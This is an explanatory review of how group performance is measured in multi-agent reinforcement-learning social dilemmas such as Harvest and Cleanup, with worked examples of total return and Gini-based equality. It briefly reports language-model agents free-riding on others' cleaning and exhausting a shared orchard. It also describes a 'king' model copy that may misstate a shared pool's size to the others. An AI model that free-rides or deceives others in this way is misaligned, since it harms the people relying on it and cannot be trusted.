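# Measuring how well a group of learning agents does in sequential social dilemmas

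## Why a group's result needs more than one number

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which behaviour that benefits each agent individually leaves the whole group worse off than cooperation would. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world, build small games of this kind to find out when self-interested learners deplete a common resource, avoid shared work or fight, and what prevents it. To compare two methods, they have to measure how well a group did, which is much harder than measuring how well a single learner did.

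An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action at each step and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one play of the game from start to reset, commonly 1,000 steps, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards in one episode. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher returns, often over thousands of episodes.

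### From a single choice to many steps

The older model of a social dilemma is a table of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

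Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas because real dilemmas rarely come down to one choice. Overfishing, for example, is a way of fishing over a whole season. Cooperation in such a setting is a property of a policy and comes in degrees, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate while it learns whether cooperating is worthwhile. Cooperation may also be harder to learn than defection, or the reverse, and a payoff table can't represent that difference.

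Their definition covered two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended it to any number N. Sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones, and let c(k) and d(k) be the average return from cooperating and from defecting when k of the *other* agents cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three things hold:

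- c(N−1) > d(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- c(N−1) > c(0): cooperating in company beats being the only cooperator.
- d(k) > c(k) when k is small, when k is large, or both. The small-k case goes by the name of fear (defecting protects an agent from exploitation) and the large-k case by the name of greed (defecting exploits the others).

The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets every condition, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0, and it has both fear (1 > 0) and greed (4 > 3). In a grid world, c and d can't be read directly from the rules, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by experiment. They changed the game to remove some agents' choice between cooperating and defecting, for instance by making them unable to clean, which forced them to free-ride. They then trained the groups and recorded what each type of agent earned as the mix varied.

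### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

Three games recur throughout this literature. All three take place on a two-dimensional grid and give an agent a reward of 1 for each apple it picks.

Gathering, from Leibo and colleagues, is the simplest of these games. Two players collect apples, and each apple reappears a fixed time after a player takes it, so the players cannot permanently deplete the supply. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits "tag" the rival, removing it from the game for a set number of steps and leaving all the apples to the shooter. Tagging itself carries no reward or penalty. Leibo and colleagues found that agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful.

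In Harvest, which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) call the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. With more than four apples nearby, the spot refills with probability 0.1 at each step, which takes about 10 steps on average. The probability is 0.05 with three or four apples nearby and 0.01 with one or two, when refilling takes about 100 steps on average. With none nearby, the spot stays empty until the episode ends. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch therefore gains 1 but leaves the patch empty for everyone for the rest of the episode. Agents also carry a time-out beam that removes a target for 25 steps with one hit, again with no direct effect on anyone's reward.

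Cleanup requires some agents to work, rather than hold back as they must in Harvest. Apples grow in a field, but more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just past that level, so no apples grow until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no direct reward, and once a few agents are doing it, any given agent does better by staying in the field to eat.

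The rules of Harvest and Cleanup vary somewhat between papers. Hughes and colleagues replaced the time-out beam in both games with a fining beam that takes 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's, and leaves the target in play. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the same penalties in a seven-agent Harvest. In the version of Cleanup in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), cleaning lowers an agent's reward by 1, and the beam both fines its target 50 and removes the target for 25 steps. Readers therefore need to know which version of Cleanup was used to interpret a return of, say, 200.

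### What a reward curve describes

The standard way to show a single agent's learning is to plot its return against training time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows such a curve for an agent in a small maze, where reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, reduced by one per cent for each step of delay. The agent's first return is below 0.2 because it takes many steps to stumble on the exit. By the end, it gets out in 15 to 17 steps and its return stays around 0.85. The curve is a sensible record of learning because the maze stays the same throughout, so apart from luck, only a better policy can raise the return.

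An agent's result depends partly on luck, because the agent starts from random settings and meets random events. One run therefore proves little, and Patterson and colleagues compare relying on it to judging a breed of rats by a single rat's trip through a maze. Researchers repeat each run with different random numbers. Each independent repetition is called a seed, and published curves usually show an average over several seeds.

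This reading no longer holds when a second learner enters the maze. From the first agent's point of view, the others are part of the environment, and Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating them this way is legitimate when their policies are frozen. If they are also learning, the environment changes while the agent learns. The agent's return may rise because it has improved or because its neighbours have started cleaning the river, and may fall because they have become quicker.

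Perolat and colleagues found that returns in the game Harvest can rise or fall as agents become more skilled. A single agent alone on a small map improved steadily and came close to the best possible route, which leaves enough apples for regrowth. On a larger map with a group of learners, at one point in training, before overharvesting partly eased for other reasons, agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random. They had learned to head for dense patches and harvest quickly, and because all of them did this, the patches died. Someone looking only at the returns would have concluded that training had failed, even though it had improved the agents' individual skill as intended.

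Something similar happens with current language models, which do not train during the game but carry written notes from one attempt to the next. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five copies of the same model on variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules to discover. Each team played the same map five times. (The paper calls each play a trial and the set of five an episode; its trial corresponds to an episode everywhere else.) In the Cleanup variant, agents found nearly all the cleaning recipes they would ever find in the first two trials, yet several teams, including GPT-6-Sol's, cleaned less and earned less in later trials. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In the Harvest variant, every team exhausted the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5's team kept it going longest and had its best result in the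 second trial. After that, its agents increasingly concluded that apples they spared would only go to someone else.

The same study shows that one agent's return reveals little about that agent. When five different models shared a single Cleanup game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. Ranking the five by return would put those models above Claude Opus 5.5, even though they benefited from its cleaning.

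Adding up everyone's returns keeps a free-rider's gain from hiding the group's loss, but the total can still hide other problems. Gallego (2026) points out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that total reward in Cleanup rises with the number of cleaners up to a peak and then falls. A group with too few cleaners can therefore get the same total as a group with too many. He argues that other measures can tell the two apart, because too little cleaning of the river limits how many apples grow, while too much leaves many cleaners without reward and a few harvesters with plenty.

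### The four measures of 2017

Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number can track how well a group does when its members' interests partly conflict, and they proposed four. Efficiency is the total return of all the agents, usually divided by the length of the episode. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when every agent earns the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, which is low if they strip the resource early. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out at a given step.

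These four measures are still in common use. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports all four for a Harvest game with twelve agents, and both of Gallego's papers adopt all four definitions. Other papers choose measures to suit their games. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses sustainability and peace in Harvest, broken down by type of agent. Mohamed and colleagues also use sustainability in Harvest, and add the return of the worst-off agent in all their games. Hughes and colleagues had already dropped peace for Cleanup in 2018 and counted the waste that agents cleared. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) goes further, reporting two measures of labour alongside total return and equality.

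Researchers also often design a separate count for each game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of these environments, records the apples left on the map in Harvest and the river tiles cleaned in Cleanup. Such counts are easy to interpret, but they don't show whether the behaviour they describe benefited anyone, since a group could keep the river clean and still eat very few apples.

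### Three groups

An invented game makes the difficulty concrete. Four agents share an orchard for 100 steps. Some apples hang there at the start, each worth 1, and more grow only if agents clear waste from a river. Cleaning pays nothing. A time-out beam removes its target for 25 steps and has no direct effect on anyone's reward. Three groups play one episode each, with the agents always listed in the same order:

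| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 40, 36, 4, 0 | 17, 18, 17, 18 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| When they ate | First two steadily throughout; third only at steps 1 to 4; fourth never | All four steadily throughout | All four at steps 2, 4, …, 20, then never again |
| Time-outs | None | Four, of 25 steps each | None |
| Units of waste cleaned | 0, 2, 30, 28 | 15, 14, 15, 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

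Group A collected the most apples, 80, compared with 70 and 40 for the other two groups. Two of its agents ate 76 of them. The other two did 58 of the 60 units of cleaning, but one got 4 apples and the other got none.

Group B did almost the same amount of cleaning and shared both the work and the apples nearly evenly. Its agents also shot one another out of the game four times. They might have eaten more without the shooting, or the time-outs might have kept enough agents away from the trees for the orchard to last. We can't tell which from the figures in the table.

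It isn't obvious which group did best. Group C looks like the failure, since its agents cleaned nothing, emptied the orchard by step 20 and had nothing to eat for the remaining 80 steps. But none of them attacked another agent or lived off another's work, and each finished with more than either of the two cleaners in Group A.

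## Total return: how much the group earns

Perolat and colleagues express total return, written U, as a rate per step, for an episode of T steps:

U = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / T

Strictly, U is the expected value of this ratio, which researchers estimate by averaging over many episodes and several seeds. In the orchard example, Groups A, B and C collected 80, 70 and 40 apples over 100 steps each, so they score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4.

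Nearly everyone reports some version of total return. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers studying games with partly conflicting interests agreed that total return is important, but agreed on little else about how to measure cooperation.

### Sum, mean and rate

In their 2017 paper, Perolat and colleagues describe U as "the average over players of sum of rewards", but their formula adds the returns without dividing by the number of players. Hughes and colleagues repeat both the description and the formula. A true average would give the three groups 0.2, 0.175 and 0.1. The groups rank the same either way if they all have the same number of agents, but with twelve agents, as in several of the 2017 experiments, the sum is twelve times the average.

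Some later papers leave out T as well. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use the plain sum, and so does *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Plain sums are easy to misread when episode lengths differ. In Harvest, seven agents reached a total of 540 over 2,000 steps in Willis and colleagues' version and 744 over 1,000 steps in that of Mohamed and colleagues. The second total is only 38 per cent higher, but the second group earned almost three times as much per step. The maps differ too, so even the per-step rates don't show which training method is better.

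Dividing by T makes episodes of different lengths comparable only if rewards arrive steadily. Group C ate its 40 apples by step 20. If all three episodes had stopped there, with everyone playing as before, Group C would have scored 2.0, Group A about 0.96 and Group B 0.7. Group C stays ahead of Group A until about step 47. Over 200 steps, Group C's score would drop to 0.2, while the other two scores would barely change. In a game with a resource that can collapse, the ranking therefore depends partly on the episode length the designer chooses.

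Group size causes a similar problem. Mohamed and colleagues ran Cleanup with three, five and seven agents and tuned the training settings separately for each size. The table shows two of their methods. One gives credit, during an agent's learning, to actions that seem to benefit the others. The other, inequity aversion, adds a penalty to an agent's training reward for earning less than others, more than others, or both.

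| Method | Figure | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for others' gains | Total | 768 | 1,286 | 1,953 |
| | Per agent | 256 | 257 | 279 |
| Inequity aversion | Total | 820 | 964 | 345 |
| | Per agent | 273 | 193 | 49 |

With the first method, the total more than doubles, but the average agent is only slightly better off. With inequity aversion, going from three agents to five raises the total by 18 per cent but lowers the mean by 29 per cent, so whether the larger group did better depends on the measure. The total is more useful for judging output, and the mean for deciding which group to join.

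How total return changes with group size also depends on whether the game is scaled to the number of agents. In Cleanup with n agents, Willis and colleagues multiplied the growth of both apples and pollution by n/7, partly because a lone agent can't clean as fast as the river fills at the normal rate. Total return then rose steadily with group size, as expected when apples grow faster. They did not scale Harvest, where a single agent earned more than any larger group. Groups of two to four still did well, but returns collapsed with five to seven agents because each agent bore a smaller share of the damage from overharvesting.

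U counts every reward in full, whereas agents usually learn to maximise a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. At a typical discount of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. A low U may therefore result partly from this discounting rather than from conflict between the agents.

### Reference points

A U of 0.8 could be close to the most the orchard can yield or a tenth of that, so we can interpret it only if we know what other kinds of play would earn in the same game.

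Random play is the easiest baseline to run, and in some games it is surprisingly hard to beat. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest, random agents earned close to the highest return the group ever reached, because they picked apples too clumsily to strip the patches. Trained agents earned less than this in the middle of training and only slightly more late in training. A plot that starts at the mid-training low can therefore make the learning look impressive unless it also shows the return from random play.

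Most papers compare against selfish learners, which train on their own rewards alone. This baseline can be very noisy. In Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent Cleanup, selfish learners earned 248 on average over eight seeds, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 198. The method that credits others' gains earned 1,286, about five times as much, but the ratio ranges from about 3 to about 26 across the selfish learners' interval. In Harvest, selfish learners earned 211, plus or minus 2, so ratios to that baseline are much more reliable.

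Selfish learners can also do badly because they fail to learn what is in their own interest. Willis and colleagues tested a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents choose among mushrooms of four colours, including red ones, worth 1 to whoever eats them, and green ones, worth 2 split among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of that colour grow. Learners that started out in a full group ate almost nothing but red and earned little. Others began alone, with more players joining during training, and these learned to eat green, which earned each of them more in the long run. Someone who saw only the first group's low total might have mistaken the game for a social dilemma and tried to make the agents less selfish.

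The best reference point is the highest total the game allows, but researchers can rarely calculate it. Escape Room, another of the games in Mohamed and colleagues' study, is simple enough. At each step, every one of N agents chooses to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least M agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent standing there gets 10. The group does best when exactly M agents pull and all the others wait at the door, which gives

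10(N − M) − M

The number of agents needed at the lever, M, is half the number of agents, N, rounded up. With five agents, the group does best when three pull the lever and lose 1 each while two leave through the door and earn 10 each, for a total of 20 − 3 = 17. If a fourth agent pulled the lever, the total would fall by 11, because that agent would lose 1 instead of earning 10. Selfish learners earn about 0, since pulling the lever only rewards other agents.

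The optimum doesn't rise steadily with group size. It is 9 for two agents, 8 for three, 17 for five and 45 for ten. A total of 8 is therefore perfect for three agents but less than half of what five could get. Dividing each total by the optimum makes groups of different sizes comparable. One of Mohamed and colleagues' methods earned about 5.5 with three agents and about 31 with ten, which is 69 per cent of the optimum in both cases.

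Nobody knows the optimum for grid games, so Willis and colleagues train a group in which every agent receives the average of everyone's rewards, and treat that group's total as the return from full cooperation. They then look for the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while the group still does about as well. In Harvest, groups earned 208 when agents kept 46 per cent, 295 when they kept 33 per cent and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. Sharing more brought no further gain.

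The true optimum must be higher than 540, because a single agent alone on the same map earned more. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven agents would have been better off if one had harvested as it did when alone, the other six had stayed idle in a corner, and all seven had shared the proceeds. A known weakness of training on a shared reward is that an agent receives the reward whether or not it contributed, so it learns little about what its own actions achieve. The return of a group trained this way is a lower bound on the optimum, and a method that matches it may still fall far short of what is possible.

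### Which rewards to count

The game's rules include fines, but no agent collects them. In Hughes and colleagues' games, the penalties of 1 and 50 mean that each hit lowers the total by 51, the reward from 51 apples. A time-out beam affects the total only by changing how many apples agents pick.

Counting fines can change how well a group appears to have done. Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained Harvest agents with an aversion to earning less than others. Such an agent has a reason to fine whoever is ahead, and in Harvest those are the agents taking apples too fast. Even one of them in a group of five deterred overharvesting, so the orchard lasted longer and the group ate many more apples than ordinary learners did. The improvement was smaller when measured by total return, because fines used up much of what the group gained. Hughes and colleagues called the method grossly inefficient because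 "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines".

Both figures are worth reporting. The number of apples eaten measures how much the group harvested, and total return measures what the agents had left after the losses from policing. Whether total return is the fairer measure depends on what the penalty of 50 represents. If it represents an injury, it belongs in the total. If it represents an ordinary fine, someone should receive the money, but no one does in these games.

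Fines can also outweigh all other rewards. In Mohamed and colleagues' seven-agent Harvest, inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish learners. Apples can't make a total negative, so the loss must have come from the beam. Even if the agents ate nothing, losing that much would take the equivalent of about 38 hits per episode. The interval was plus or minus 4,576, so results varied enormously between seeds and the average doesn't represent a typical run.

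Rewards that exist only to steer training are a different matter, and they should stay out of U. The inequity penalty is one of these. In the version that Hughes and colleagues took from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, agent i's adjusted reward is

R_i − α/(N−1) × (sum of others' leads over i) − β/(N−1) × (sum of i's leads over others)

Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They applied the penalty at every step to a running tally of recent rewards. If it is instead applied once to the orchard groups' final returns, Group A's total falls from 80 to −176, almost entirely because its two cleaners are so far behind. Group B's falls from 70 to 63, and Group C's stays at 40. Group A drops from first to last even though no agent's apple count has changed. A researcher who added up adjusted rewards would be reporting a measure of equality as the group's output, and a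 method trained with a heavier penalty would score lower for the same behaviour.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* includes only the rewards from the game itself in U. During training, its agents also adjust one another's rewards by exchanging messages about how much they earn. Including these adjustments could change U, because they don't always cancel out. They do with two agents, since whatever one gains the other loses. But in larger groups, each agent uses only the smallest of the differences it sends and the smallest of those it receives, so the adjustments can add up to more or less than zero.

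Actual payments between agents should cancel in the total, provided that both the giver's loss and the receiver's gain are counted. Du and colleagues describe gifting, in which an agent can give some of its own reward to another as one of its actions, so the giver loses what the receiver gains. They also describe Learning to Incentivise Others, a method in which agents learn how much to pay their neighbours for their actions. In this method, the receiver's reward includes the payment, but the giver's cost appears only in a separate training objective. Suppose the first agent in Group A paid the fourth 10 apples for cleaning. The returns would be 30, 36, 4 and 10, and the total would still be 80. Counting the receipt but not the cost would give 90, and the group could raise its score indefinitely by having its agents pay each other.

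### Scoring agents among unfamiliar partners

Researchers often want to know how good a training method's agents are, but a group's total in self-play, where agents meet only those they trained with, is a poor guide to that. Group A's first agent ate 40 apples and cleaned nothing. Four copies of it would have had only the apples that were there at the start. The group's 80 apples depended on its particular mix of eaters and cleaners, so the total can't be attributed to any single agent. Agents that train together also adapt to one another's habits, and a high total may reflect only that adaptation.

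Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from DeepMind, instead tests agents alongside others they did not encounter in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the protocol, and Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). Developers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. During the test, these agents, called the focal population, can no longer learn, and they share the game with a background population of unfamiliar agents. The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the mean return of the focal agents alone.

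In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers. In others they are visitors and have to work out the conventions the background agents follow. For Cleanup, Agapiou and colleagues built a background agent that cleans only while others are cleaning, so a visitor that relies on it to do all the cleaning will soon run out of apples.

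Agapiou and colleagues chose this score over total return partly because Melting Pot includes purely competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the total is always zero. But the score leaves out the background population. A visitor gets a high per-capita return whether it lives off dependable cleaners or drives the background agents away from the apples. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background population's return, to see whether the visitors harmed it.

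This test gives different results from self-play. Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others on the group's average reward. Overall, the selfish agents scored slightly better when playing with unfamiliar agents. In Cleanup, though, only agents trained on the group's average did significantly better than random play.

To compare scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario. The rescaled scores can be very misleading when random play does much worse than selfish play. In the game Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Random agents get large negative returns, selfish ones about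 zero and cooperative ones large positive returns. None of the agents in the study learned to cooperate, yet their rescaled scores looked excellent because random play was so much worse. For example, if random play earned −300 and the best agent earned 10 (invented numbers), an agent that earned 0 would score 0.97.

### Transfers between agents

On any scale, U stays the same however the rewards are divided among the agents. Group A would still have a U of 0.8 if its first agent had taken all 80 apples, or if each agent had taken 20.

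The reward exchange that Willis and colleagues use makes this exact. Each agent keeps a share s of its return and splits the rest equally among the others:

R'_i = s R_i + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × (sum of the others' returns)

Every apple goes to somebody, so the new returns add up to the old total for any value of s. With s = 0.5, Group A's returns of 40, 36, 4 and 0 become 26.7, 25.3, 14.7 and 13.3. With s = 0.25, each of the four agents gets 20.

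An exchange can still raise U indirectly, because agents may behave differently once they expect to share. Before Willis and colleagues introduced the exchange in Cleanup, three of the seven agents in one recorded run cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with the exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. That agent's return is zero if one counts the apples it picked and a share of everybody's harvest if one counts what it received, but the group's total is the same either way.

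## Equality: the Gini coefficient applied to returns

Because total return ignores how a group divides its rewards, Perolat and colleagues report equality alongside it. The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between agents' returns and compares them with what the group earned altogether, and equality is one minus the result:

E = 1 − (sum over all i and j of |R_i − R_j|) / (2N × sum of all R_i)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not its direction.

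### From gaps to a score

Group A's returns were 40, 36, 4 and 0. The returns of its six pairs of agents differ by 4, 36, 40, 32, 36 and 4, which adds up to 152. Since i and j each run through all the agents, the formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 304. It also compares each agent with itself, which adds 0. With N = 4 and total returns of 80, the denominator is 2 × 4 × 80 = 640. The Gini coefficient is 304/640 = 0.475, and E is 1 − 0.475 = 0.525.

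The Gini coefficient is easier to understand as the average gap between returns divided by twice the average return. The 16 gaps in the formula add up to 304 apples, so the average gap is 304/16 = 19. The average return is 20, so the coefficient is 19/40, or 0.475 again.

In Group B, with returns of 17, 18, 17 and 18, four pairs of agents differ by one apple and two pairs don't differ, so E is 1 − 8/560 = 0.986. Group C's agents all got 10, so E is exactly 1.

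Group C therefore gets the best possible score, 1, even though it stripped its orchard by step 20. It would also score 1 if each agent had eaten a single apple, because multiplying every return by the same number changes the gaps and the total in the same proportion. This is useful for comparing games with different reward scales, but it also means that a group with equally low returns scores as well as one with equally high returns.

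Published experiments also show that returns can be equal because everyone has almost nothing. Qin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 individuals who could contribute resources to local pools, which grew and were then distributed to their members. When every member got an equal share whether or not it had contributed, individuals stopped contributing. On three of the four types of network tested, average resources and the Gini coefficient both fell to nearly zero. On the fourth, resources also fell to nearly zero, but the Gini coefficient rose to nearly 1 because a very few individuals held what little remained.

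A milder case comes from the two-agent Harvest game in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Selfish learners scored 0.99 on equality, the highest of the four methods, while leaving hardly any apples on the map. The paper's own method scored 0.96 and earned about 50% more per step (0.72 compared with 0.49). All the methods used the same single seed, so a difference of 0.03 in equality means little. The 0.99 is not a sign of cooperation, because two equally fast agents racing to collect all the apples will end up with similar returns.

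If no agent earns anything, the formula becomes 0/0 and E is undefined. Qin and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0, so a group that earns nothing counts as perfectly equal. This is arithmetically defensible, but anyone averaging E over many runs should know how many of the perfect scores came from groups that earned nothing.

### Groups of different sizes

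One would expect E to be 0 when a single agent takes everything, but it isn't. Suppose one agent gets R and the rest get nothing. That agent differs from each of the N − 1 others by R, and the others don't differ among themselves. Counting each pair twice gives 2(N − 1)R, and dividing by 2NR gives a Gini coefficient of (N − 1)/N. So

E = 1 − (N − 1)/N = 1/N

The lowest possible value of E is 0.5 for two agents, 0.25 for four and about 0.08 for twelve, provided that no return is negative. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which scores two players on reaching a goal with chips to spare, therefore describes a Gini coefficient of 0.5 as "complete inequality". In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), committees of three divide a dollar, and the coefficient is 2/3 when one member takes all of it. When one player gets everything,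 E is therefore 0.5 in the first game and 0.33 in the second.

The floor also affects how to read a percentage change. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a language model drew money from a shared pool that regrew each round. When the copies had equal powers, their payoffs were almost perfectly equal. In the harshest variant, one copy was a "king" that told the others the size of the pool, truthfully or not, and then took as much as it liked of what remained after they had drawn. Equality fell by 28.6 per cent on average across the models, and by 75 per cent for Grok-4.1.

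Payoffs in this game can't be negative, so E can't go below 0.25, and the largest possible fall is 75 per cent, from 1 to 0.25. Grok-4.1 had a fall of that size, so its king must have ended up with practically everything. The average fall of 28.6 per cent was more than a third of the maximum.

The simplest repair is to replace 2N with 2(N − 1), as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does:

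E = 1 − (sum over all i and j of |R_i − R_j|) / (2(N − 1) × sum of all R_i)

This amounts to leaving out each agent's comparison with itself. Group A has 12 comparisons between different agents, with an average gap of 304/12 = 25.3 apples. Dividing by 40 gives 0.633, so E falls from 0.525 to 0.367. Group B scores 0.981 and Group C still scores 1. When one agent takes everything, E is now 0 for any group size.

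Readers can convert between the two versions without knowing the individual returns. If E is the original value, the new value is (N × E − 1)/(N − 1), which is 2E − 1 for two agents. In the two-agent Cleanup game from the same paper, for example, selfish learners scored 0.34 and the paper's method scored 0.77. The original formula would give 0.67 and about 0.89, which makes the selfish learners look far less unequal and halves the gap between the methods.

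The original version has one advantage. If m of N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it gives m/N, the fraction of the group that benefits. The repaired version gives (m − 1)/(N − 1).

| Outcome | E with 2N | E with 2(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One of two agents takes everything | 0.5 | 0 |
| One of four agents takes everything | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two of four agents share everything | 0.5 | 0.33 |
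| Six of twelve agents share everything | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Group A | 0.525 | 0.367 |

If two copies of Group A are combined into a group of eight agents, the original E stays at 0.525, while the repaired E rises from 0.367 to 0.457. The original doesn't change when a group doubles with the same pattern of returns, while the repaired version has the same worst-case value for every group size. No single formula has both properties, so papers that compare groups of different sizes need to state which one they use.

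### Negative returns

Both versions assume that returns are zero or more, which can fail in any game with fines. For example, if four agents have returns of 30, 10, −20 and −10, the gaps between pairs add up to 170, or 340 when counted twice, while the returns total only 10. The original formula then gives E = 1 − 340/(2 × 4 × 10) = −3.25.

A value of −3.25 suggests extraordinary inequality, but most of it comes from the small total. The table shows what happens if every agent's return goes up or down by the same amount, which leaves all the gaps as they were:

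| Returns | Total | E |
|---|---|---|
| 35, 15, −15, −5 | 30 | −0.42 |
| 30, 10, −20, −10 | 10 | −3.25 |
| 28, 8, −22, −12 | 2 | −20.25 |
| 27.5, 7.5, −22.5, −12.5 | 0 | undefined |
| 25, 5, −25, −15 | −10 | 5.25 |

As the total return approaches zero from above, E falls towards minus infinity. Once the total is negative, any gap between the agents' returns puts E above 1, and less equal groups score higher than more equal ones with the same total. For example, four agents that each lose 25 score 1, but if three of them lose 10 and the fourth loses 70, E rises to 1.45.

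Gallego reports negative values of this kind for ten agents in Cleanup. The policies Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on its first attempt had an average equality of −3.06, with individual results from −15.9 to 1.00. A method that improved the prompt instead of the policy's code averaged −1.75. When Claude revised its policies using only the average reward as a guide, their equality averaged −0.47. When Gallego gave the models these scores as feedback, he added a note defining negative values as "highly unequal".

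An E of −15.9 means that the average gap between agents was about 34 times the average return. We can't tell from the score alone whether the gaps were huge or the average was tiny. The mean of −3.06 is also hard to interpret, since a few groups with totals near zero can outweigh all the others. A median would be less sensitive to those groups.

The published values also don't quite fit the published formula. The first policies written by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had totals as low as −2.32 per step. A negative total should give an E of at least 1, but the highest equality reported for these policies is 0.73. The software may have divided by the absolute value of the total, which would keep E from exceeding 1.

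A better repair is to ignore the sign of each return separately. Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, needed one because their agents could end up in debt. They simulated groups of 30 to 200 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners they could drop, at a cost of 2 per partner per turn. Their inequality index divides by the sum of the absolute payoffs, so the matching measure of equality is

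E = 1 − (sum over all i and j of |R_i − R_j|) / (2(N − 1) × sum of all |R_i|)

This score always lies between 0 and 1. For any two agents, |R_i − R_j| ≤ |R_i| + |R_j|. Summing the right-hand side over all ordered pairs of different agents gives the denominator, because each |R_i| appears 2(N − 1) times, so the fraction can't exceed 1. If no return is negative, the formula is the same as the 2(N − 1) version, so Group A still scores 0.367.

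For returns of 30, 10, −20 and −10, the absolute values add up to 70, and E = 1 − 340/420 = 0.19. The other four rows of the table also score 0.19, including the one whose returns total zero. If all the payoffs are zero, Abián and colleagues set inequality to 0.

Once the measure reaches its limit, it no longer reflects the size of a loss. With two agents, returns of 10 and −1 give an E of 0, and so do returns of 10 and −100. Four agents that each lose 50 still score 1. Abián and colleagues therefore also report the share of agents whose payoff is negative, which is half the group in both two-agent examples. This share doesn't measure the size of the losses either, but it distinguishes a group in which everyone loses 50 from one in which everyone gains 50.

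Another option is to apply the Gini coefficient to the number of apples each agent ate. Apple counts can't be negative, which avoids the problem, but they measure only how evenly the agents divided the harvest, leaving out fines and any reward lost by cleaning. Suppose two agents in Gallego's version of Cleanup eat 20 apples each, and one of them also cleans 15 times, losing 1 unit of reward each time. Equality in apples is 1, but the agents' returns are 20 and 5, for which the original formula gives 0.7.

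### Averaging over episodes and runs

Researchers usually report results from several episodes, so they have to decide whether to average each agent's returns before calculating equality, or calculate equality for each episode and then average the scores. Perolat and colleagues leave this open. Their formulas for total return, sustainability and peace include an expected value, but their formula for equality doesn't.

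Averaging E over episodes can give a very different result from averaging the returns first. Suppose two agents take turns, so that one gets 10 and the other 0 in the first episode, and they swap in the next. With the original formula, each episode has an E of 0.5, the worst possible for two agents, so the average is also 0.5. If we average each agent's returns first, both agents have 5 and E is 1.

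Both answers are correct. The long-run figure is more relevant if the agents can save what they earn, because a bad episode followed by a good one then does little harm. If an agent needs something to eat in every episode, the per-episode figure is more relevant.

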